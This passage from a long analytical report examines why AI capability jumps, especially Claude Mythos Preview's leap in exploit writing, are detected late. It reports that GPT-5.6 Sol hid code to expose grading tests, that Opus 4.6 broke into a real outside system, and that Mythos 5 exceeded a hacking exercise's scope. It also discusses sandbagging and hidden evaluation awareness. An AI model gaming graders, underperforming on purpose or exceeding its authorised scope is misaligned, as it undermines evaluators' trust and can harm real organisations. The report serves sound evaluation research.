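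Outsiders, meanwhile, had older information. In March, Anthropic wrote publicly that Opus 4.6 was "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". That was true of Opus 4.6, but the company's staff had already been using a model without that weakness for at least several days. Anthropic had also published a new version of its scaling policy and a report on the risks from its models on February 24, the day internal use began. A forum commenter, joanv, later asked whether that report should have mentioned Mythos, but acknowledged that the added risk may not have been clear yet.

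The public first heard of the model by accident. On March 26, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One file was a draft blog post about Claude Mythos. According to the draft, the company had finished training the model, considered it "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and planned to let defenders use it first. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing software. It confirmed the model existed, called it "a step change", and said a small group of customers was already testing it.

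Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 42 days after internal use began. It published the system card and the red team's technical account that day, and said it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities found were still unpatched, so Anthropic kept their details secret.

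If the security staff first noticed the ability between February 24 and 28, the public disclosure delay was 26 to 30 days counting to the leak, or 38 to 42 days counting to the announcement. The leak gave outsiders only the company's opinion of the model, and they had to wait another 12 days for any measurements.

Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* noted that no developer had delayed the general release of a major language model over fears of harm to society since OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in 2019. It also pointed to a commercial motive for holding back Claude Mythos Preview, which was very expensive to run when Anthropic was already short of computing power. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the model was, and the test results are a better guide.

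### The size of the jump

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce a known flaw from a description (1,507 tasks) | 67% | 83% |
| Write an exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| Take full control of a fully patched open-source program (about 7,000 starting points) | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym: exploit a known flaw within two hours (898 tasks) | 15 | 157 |
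| ExploitBench: run any code in Chrome's JavaScript engine (41 flaws) | 0 | 21 |

The jump was mostly in exploiting flaws. On the Firefox test, the success rate rose from less than 1% to 72%, and Mythos Preview got partial control in 29 further attempts. A developer that had looked only at CyberGym would have seen an improvement of 16 percentage points and might not have found it unusual.

An exploit works only if every step in a long series works, so all-or-nothing scoring may explain part of this jump, as it did in the arithmetic tests that Schaeffer and colleagues studied. One of Anthropic's tests fits that pattern. Carlini and colleagues graded each crash in the open-source programs on a five-step scale of severity. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes on the two lowest steps, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6. It reached the highest step, full control, ten times, while Opus 4.6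 never did. Giving partial credit for the less severe crashes makes the same improvement look much less abrupt, though full control is what matters to an attacker.

In the Firefox test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, in a version of the browser whose flaws Mozilla, its developer, had since fixed. The test used only the JavaScript engine, without the real browser's sandbox and other defences, so these exploits would not have let a website take over anyone's computer. Nearly all of the 181 successes relied on the same two bugs, so they were many repetitions of a few exploits. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models, but according to Understanding AI it mostly made only partial progress.

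The last two rows of the table come from tests that were not available in February. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that when Anthropic announced the model, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to capture its abilities. University researchers then produced two harder benchmarks, and Anthropic published the results on May 22, 87 days after internal use began. Anthropic ran the trials of its own models on both benchmarks, although ExploitBench's developers checked the results and transcripts.

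Outside evidence points the same way. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in writing exploits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), described it as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In April, Mozilla said it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, 2026). A US official later said Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems within hours (The Next Web, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, 2026).

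### Whether Anthropic could have expected it

Carlini and colleagues wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the model's hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and say the same improvements make it better at fixing flaws. By contrast, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described the model as the first it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities, Nolan reports.

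The word "explicitly" matters because a model can learn about hacking without training aimed at it. In a few cases, when Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, it referred to published walkthroughs of those attacks. Models had also shown signs of getting better at hacking before then. Opus 4.6 could already find serious flaws, and models were improving quickly on hacking benchmarks, faster in 2025 than the forecasters in Epoch AI's survey had expected. But Anthropic's staff were surprised by the size of the jump in a single model, from almost never completing an exploit to doing so routinely.

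### Mistakes that Anthropic found late

In the same system card, Anthropic admitted that late in testing it had discovered oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. It was not confident that it had found them all.

Anthropic's tests had two faults that would make a model look weaker than it is. A bug had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of text at once, although they could handle a million, so Anthropic had to rerun its AI research tests on Opus 4.6. On Cybench, the grading had marked some correct answers as wrong. Neither fault would look suspicious to someone who expected a modest score. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, listed errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. The company did not think they posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but said that the same standard of care would not be enough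 for more capable models. Errors of this size could not have hidden a jump in hacking ability as large as Mythos Preview's, but they might have hidden a smaller one.

### How other models compare

A developer can take months to discover an incident even when the evidence is in its own files. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a hacking test. The instructions had described a simulation with no internet connection, but the test was misconfigured. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and learned of the break-in only in August, about seven months after it happened.

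Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found the incident. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 test records had turned up three similar incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on July 30, but the search had missed one set of records. Staff came across that set while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. A developer can therefore miss an ability that a model showed during a test if nobody reads the record of what the model did.

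Outsiders made the unexpected finding about a later model, Mythos 5. AISI reported on August 4 that in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test, the model went beyond the exercise's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed 80 days later, on October 23. Anthropic has kept the review before internal deployment that it introduced for Mythos Preview. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a section on this review and lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

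OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was less surprising because OpenAI had trained it for cybersecurity. It was the first OpenAI model to be rated "high" in that area, and Nolan reports that the company disclosed this at release. Published assessments can also go out of date quickly. In late October 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which was not yet available to the public but looked like a large leap over Gemini 4 Argon, a model only two weeks older. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, had just reviewed Google's safety documents for Argon and wrote that Carbon largely invalidated his review.

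## Why tests miss capabilities a model has

### Tests that have become too easy

Claude Mythos Preview's perfect score on Cybench set only a lower limit on its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a bad model and a terrible one also both score 0%, so a benchmark can compare models only when they score between 0% and 100%. Models improve so quickly that each benchmark is useful for only a short time.

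Even just below the maximum, a small difference in score can conceal a large difference in ability. Suppose one model solves 98% of short problems and another solves 99%, and a harder task consists of many such problems in a row, all of which the model must get right. If errors are independent, the chances of finishing are:

| Problems in a row | Model that solves 98% | Model that solves 99% |
|---|---|---|
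| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 13% |

The weaker model, which solves 98% of the easy test's problems, has an even chance of finishing a task made up of 34 such problems. The stronger model, which solves 99%, has an even chance of finishing a task of 69. A difference of one percentage point on the easy test therefore means a model can manage tasks about twice as long. A tester could hardly tell the two apart from a single run through 35 problems, since the weaker model has a 49% chance of a perfect score and the stronger one 70%. The tester would need about 2,300 attempts from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

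Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the true gap may be smaller than the table suggests, though it may also be larger. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that a small increase in score can reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse. Benchmark scores usually put models in the right order, but finding a jump also requires knowing how far apart the models are.

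Twice within months, METR had too few long tasks to measure a new model's time horizon precisely. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reproduces METR's warning that it could not set a reliable upper limit for that model. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more. Opus 4.6 then came out, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its estimated horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Compared with Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, that range covers everything from almost no improvement to a thirteenfold increase.

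The larger set of tasks also made progress look faster. For models since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the old tasks may have hidden part of a speed-up.

A harder test is the obvious remedy, but it may not stay hard enough for long. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. AISI then built a series of harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time, so Zero Energy did not give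 a precise measure of any of the three models' abilities.

Harder tests also cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000 to make. Much of the expense of measuring time horizons is paying people to do the tasks. Having two people each attempt 100 tasks that take 27 hours each would require 5,400 hours of skilled work, or about three years for one full-time employee.

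Epoch AI's remedy is to combine many benchmarks into one scale. If models A and B have both taken an easy test, and B and C have both taken a hard one, B's results show roughly how A compares with C. The combined scale extends well beyond any single benchmark, but only as long as the strongest model still fails part of at least one benchmark.

### Abilities that nobody thought to test

A developer can test well for everything it worries about and still miss an ability it has no test for, as OpenAI did with GPT-3's ability to build websites. Anthropic let outside groups, including government organisations, test Mythos Preview in areas such as hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People had already identified all of these dangers. If the model had been unexpectedly good at manipulating commodity markets, for example, those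 testers would have had no reason to check for it.

Tests also tend to cover tasks whose answers a computer can check. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work. Training has a similar bias, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can recognise success. The abilities that training improves fastest therefore tend to be the easiest to test, which is mildly reassuring. But abilities also carry over from one field to another, and Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to this effect.

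The main remedy is to let many people use the model for varied work and note what surprises them. The Mythos Preview system card was Anthropic's first to include an "Impressions" section of striking outputs that staff had collected over several weeks. It even covers how the model responds to someone who keeps typing "hi".

How long an unexpected ability takes to come to light depends mostly on how much people use the model. Suppose one request in 100,000 would reveal the ability. A company whose staff make 5,000 requests a day would wait 20 days on average to see one. After a release that brings a million requests a day, the average wait would be under two and a half hours. These figures assume that whoever makes the request recognises the ability, which specialists are much more likely to do.

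### Tests that stop too soon

Testers limit how long a model can work on each task, usually by capping the number of tokens it can process. A model may fail a task only because it reaches the cap. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared models' results on the same tasks with small and large token budgets. On its set of narrow hacking tasks, the success rate rose steadily with the budget. About 8% of the tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some of those took up to 50 million. On two public software-engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

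A model with a larger budget can continue a single attempt for longer, which gives it time to explore and fix its mistakes, or it can start again. An attacker may need only one success, and if each fresh attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success and fifty give 92%.

Small token budgets hurt results most on long tasks. AISI compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it, across 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship was a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that would show a jump. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with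 fewer than 30 million tokens.

For the strongest models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated time horizon on hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to 14. In February 2026, AISI had estimated, using the lower limit, that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months, so a test with the lower limit would have shown roughly what the higher limit would have shown a year earlier.

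The cap also makes progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models from the past year, the trend in hacking horizons was about 60% steeper with the large budget. Even with the small budget, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the earlier trend, and AISI couldn't tell at the time whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster progress.

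Larger token budgets don't always raise scores. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit, and little gain where feedback is weak or absent. If a low score stopped rising well before the budget ran out, more tokens probably wouldn't have changed it, although better prompts or scaffolding might have. A score that was still rising is only a lower limit on what the model can do. Mythos Preview's results on simulated networks were still improving at 100 million tokens, the highest budget AISI used for them.

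AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define the smallest one that gives an informative result. It is also developing ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Cost is the main obstacle, since AISI notes that too high a budget wastes money on unproductive tokens. It cites a measure from the company Irregular, cost per success, which divides the total cost of attempts by the number that succeed. This cost can fall after testing ends, so a task that is too expensive to be worth trying when a model comes out may be affordable a year later.

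### Faulty tasks and faulty graders

Some tasks are impossible because a file is missing or the instructions leave out something the model needs. In other cases the grading program marks a correct answer wrong, as happened to Anthropic on Cybench. Both faults lower the score and aren't obvious unless someone reads the records of failed attempts.

METR acknowledges that broken tasks affect time horizons. The effect is greatest when the required success rate is high. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time task length doubles, and 10% of tasks at every length are broken. To succeed on 50% of all tasks, the model must solve 56% of the sound ones, which makes its measured 50% horizon a fifth shorter than it should be. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it must solve 89% of the sound ones, which halves its measured 80% horizon. If more than a fifth of the tasks were broken, even a perfect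 model could not reach 80%.

Evaluators can find flawed tasks by examining the ones that strong models fail, then fix or remove them. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR removed flawed tasks in its January update. It also added longer tasks in that update, so it's unclear from the change in results how much removing the flawed tasks contributed.

In a separate reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) isolated the effect of one correction to how METR measures the human time for a task. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and ignores those who failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for the failures raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. That would turn a 12-hour horizon into one of 15 to 18 hours with no change in the model.

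The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. Testers can therefore trust METR's estimate of how fast AI is improving more than the horizon of any single model, but spotting a jump in a single model depends on that model's horizon. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility the available data couldn't confirm or rule out.

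Automatic graders can also score work too high. METR reports that models do worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. A program that passes every automatic check may still be too poorly written or documented to use. Fixing a benchmark can therefore lower a score as well as raise it, and no one knows in advance which will happen.

### Models that recognise a test

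Even a well-designed test can produce a low score if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, without deliberately underperforming.

Anthropic now tests its models for both sandbagging and evaluation awareness. The Mythos Preview system card has a section on possible sandbagging in tests of dangerous abilities, and another on what Anthropic calls unverbalized evaluation awareness, in which the model's internal signals suggest that it has recognised a test although its written reasoning doesn't mention one. Researchers also suppressed those signals during the assessment. If suppressing them changes a model's results, the original results are a poor guide to ordinary use.

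Even a modest chance of sandbagging makes a low score much less reassuring. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack some ability, and its test detects the ability nine times out of ten if the model tries. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability drops from 50% to 9%. But if there is also a 20% chance that a model with the ability would hold back, the chance drops only to 22%.

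Repeating a failed test adds much less evidence than usual when the model may be holding back. If the model would hold back every time, no number of repeats can bring the chance that it has the ability below about 17%. The developer needs different evidence, such as results from everyday work or from a version of the model with further training on the task. A high score doesn't raise this doubt, because a model can't hold back and still solve the problem, but testers must still rule out cheating and leaked answers.

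### METR's update of November 2026

The capability update that METR published on November 20, 2026 illustrates several of these problems. Kinniment and colleagues tested publicly available models on skills relevant to AI research and development. They kept METR's usual measure of difficulty but added tasks much longer than the original ones, and open-ended tasks whose answers no program can check.

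On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. Time horizons doubled about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. All the models were public, so these results don't cover any stronger ones that companies were already using internally.

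Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But recent models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

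According to the update's title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", partly because they are improving so quickly. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, models outgrow a set of tasks in about seven months if its longest tasks take four times as long as the current horizon. To time each new set of tasks, METR must find people to do them, which takes longer as the tasks get longer. When a model outperforms those people, their times also become a less natural measure of its ability.

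Equal increases on METR's time-horizon scale are not always equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set. For these systems, difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of an apparent burst of progress on METR's chart may only reflect models passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

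Open-ended tasks are hard to test for a different reason, which is that researchers must judge the results themselves. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

Sources also disagree about what the checkable tasks reveal about ordinary work. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. Naam used other benchmark scores to reconstruct METR's trend and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest models on September 1. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work (an implied horizon of about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

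Naam concludes that the charts badly overstate what AI can do. The gap between the charts and results on real tasks is too large to dismiss, but problems with the real tasks may explain some of it. Naam discusses the objection that some of these tasks are impossible, which would lower an 80% horizon just as broken benchmark tasks would. Employees may also give a model less context than a test designer would. A company's internal record can therefore understate an ability for some of the same reasons as a formal test. A jump in coding would probably show up in METR's results within one round of testing, but a jump in research judgement might take several rounds to confirm.

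## What outside evaluators find, and how long they need

Some developers also let outside organisations test a model before release. These evaluators could notice an ability the company's staff had missed, but they usually get the model late and for only a week or two.

### Who tests from outside

METR mainly tests whether models can carry out long tasks and AI research without human help. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, and the other three cover Chinese models that it tested on its own. It takes no payment for evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

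The British government's AISI has been building its testing team since November 2023 to give governments evidence about what models can do, as it explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GPT-5's abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compared outside testing at eight companies.

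OpenAI also brought in specialists for GPT-5, including SecureBio for biological risks and Apollo Research for deception by the model. Google pays its outside testers but doesn't name them. The Institute found no mention of outside testing before release for the models it checked from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Academics generally have to wait until the public can use a model.

### How long they get

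miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected access times from system cards and evaluators' reports, using an AI model and spot-checking its work. Developers often publish no figure, so these cases may not be typical.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Access or testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
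| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, with access from 28 days before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access from 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
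| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Even a routine test can take up most of such a window. To measure a time horizon, METR runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. These could in theory be done in a day, but METR first has to set up access to an unreleased model, and it often has to restart runs because the software or a task breaks. Several people then review the runs in which the model may have cheated. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, even though METR has already built the tasks.

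Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Of the access periods in the table, only METR's with GPT-5 may have lasted that long, and it is unclear whether it continued until release. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google gave an outside tester three to five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI gave an outside tester more than five weeks with Grok 4. Neither company named its tester.

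A short testing period is most harmful when the evaluator has to develop a new test. Apollo Research received a first version of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before release, and a second version two days later. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments to take significant time to develop. Evaluators who saw hints of an unexpected ability would face the same problem, since nobody would have a test ready for it.

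The developer's staff may also have been using the model for some time. OpenAI put GPT-5 into broad internal use before the outside tests had finished. xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai said that their outside tests finished before broad internal use began.

### What developers withhold

OpenAI gave at least some outside testers of GPT-5 a helpful-only version. Google gave testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, at most, the ordinary model with its safety filters off, which could still refuse some requests.

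Evaluators also learn more if they can read the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR judge that the model was probably not holding back, and it exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

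METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI again gave METR access to the model's reasoning, along with the final model and a version without guardrails, all through a programming interface. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators now need white-box access, which lets them examine and alter the signals inside a model. Without it, they may not detect a model that recognises a test but doesn't mention this in its reasoning.

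Confidentiality agreements restrict what evaluators can publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

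### What outsiders measured in Mythos Preview

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval falls inside Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so these figures can't show whether Mythos Preview was a jump.

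METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February had already described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview to its public chart on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That was 31 days after the announcement and 73 days after Anthropic's staff had begun using the model. METR publishes a time horizon only once the model is public, so Anthropic's decision about when to announce accounts for part of the delay.

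AISI got a clearer result because it tested hacking directly. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran it on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

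The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment. It got stuck in the exercise's ordinary computer network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

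AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one had failed to do, and Epoch AI found independently that the April version was much stronger than an early one. Epoch put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5.

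METR's March figure is therefore for a weaker model than the one Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing's members. AISI concluded that a capability jump can occur between versions of one model. An evaluator who tests only an early version could miss it.

### The test on classified systems

US intelligence agencies tried Mythos on much better-protected targets. An anonymous US official said that the agencies and Anthropic had run the test together through Project Glasswing, and that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Associated Press). The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

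Senator Mark Warner had made a much stronger claim at a Senate hearing on June 11, saying that Mythos had needed only hours to break into nearly every classified system the country has. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. The official's account does not support Warner's, because breaking in requires a working exploit and usually a way past several other defences. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

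Warner had mentioned the exercise only briefly and second-hand, while the official described it directly and carefully distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them. The official's account is therefore safer to rely on, although it comes from a single unnamed person. As Finley reports them, neither account gives the date of the test, the number of systems or the help the model received. The "hours" measure how fast the model worked once the test had begun, so they don't show when its hacking ability was discovered. Anthropic's security staff had noticed that ability in February.

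### Whether outsiders find what developers have missed

In the published cases, outside evaluators have mostly confirmed or measured abilities that the developer already knew about. For example, METR placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1, which matched OpenAI's own results. AISI's work on Mythos Preview was more informative because it showed that the model could link many steps into a complete attack, but Anthropic already considered it exceptionally good at hacking.

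Evaluators often set out to show that a model falls short of some dangerous level, which takes less time than finding out everything it can do. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR recalled that after testing GPT-5 it had concluded that further incremental development was very unlikely to produce the abilities it was worried about unless the trend broke dramatically. That conclusion is useful reassurance about ordinary progress but not about a capability jump, since a jump would be such a break.

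GPT-5.6 Sol shows how an evaluator may have to fall back on the developer's own evidence. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffolding. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
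|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. Both are reasonable evidence, but a faulty test at OpenAI could have misled METR too, and the trend is least reliable for a model that departs from it.

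Outsiders have more often found unexpected behaviour. AISI found that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a hacking exercise, and Anthropic found the records of Opus 4.6's break-in while gathering material for METR. Outside reviewers can also find weaknesses in a company's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks from its models and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR had not found a new ability in this case.

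The published record may understate what outside evaluators find. Evaluators normally take an early finding to the developer, which may reproduce it and describe it in its own system card. OpenAI makes the final decision on which parts of an evaluator's report appear in its system cards, and Google's staff write up the outside results themselves, so readers often can't tell who noticed an ability first.

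### How far academic studies lag behind

Academics test AI on a far wider range of work than specialist evaluators do, including medicine, law and teaching, so they might notice abilities that nobody else was looking for. But most of them test old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit first released in May, searched a database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and identified 18,574 that evaluated language models.

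One study of papers that tested AI models compared the strongest model tested in each paper with the strongest model available to the public at the time. It measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined benchmark scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. At that rate, the median paper was about a year behind, although Opus is also a higher tier of model than Sonnet.

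The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a delay of 180 days between testing and publication. Assuming a full year instead lowered the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points. These papers may be more careful than most, but their smaller gap suggests that the headline figure could be too high.

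The direction of the gap is much more certain, since the median was positive under every assumption and in every field, ranging from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education. The median gap grew by about 4.07 points a year. GPT-4o was still the most common model in papers from the first quarter of 2026. In 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026, the strongest model was GPT-3.5 or older, though many of these papers specified only "ChatGPT", so the audit relied on an assumed version.

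Researchers often chose a weak model even when the same developer offered a better one. In 4,014 papers, a stronger model from the same family was available and had come out within 90 days of the one tested. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points. This median is sensitive to GPT-4's release date because most of these papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-4. Correcting that date by one day reduced the median to 8.54.

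The papers also reported little about elicitation. Of those that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, only 2.2% stated in the abstract whether it was on, and 21.2% did so in the full text. Only 5.6% of papers on models that could use tools reported whether the model had access to any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied. Readers usually can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because the researchers had switched off something it needed.

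Despite this, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. A doctor might read that "AI" fails at diagnosis when the researchers tested only one cheap, outdated model. Gringras and Salahshoor did not find that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones, so the lag doesn't seem to be the main reason some studies are pessimistic.

They didn't repeat any of the studies with newer models, and they point out that a result from an old model can still be true of a new one. An AI model did most of the reading and classifying, and the search probably found only about 60% of the relevant papers. Even with these caveats, academics seem unlikely to notice a jump first. They may contribute most by building harder tests that others can run on new models, as university researchers did with the two exploit benchmarks for Mythos Preview.

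### The case for earlier access

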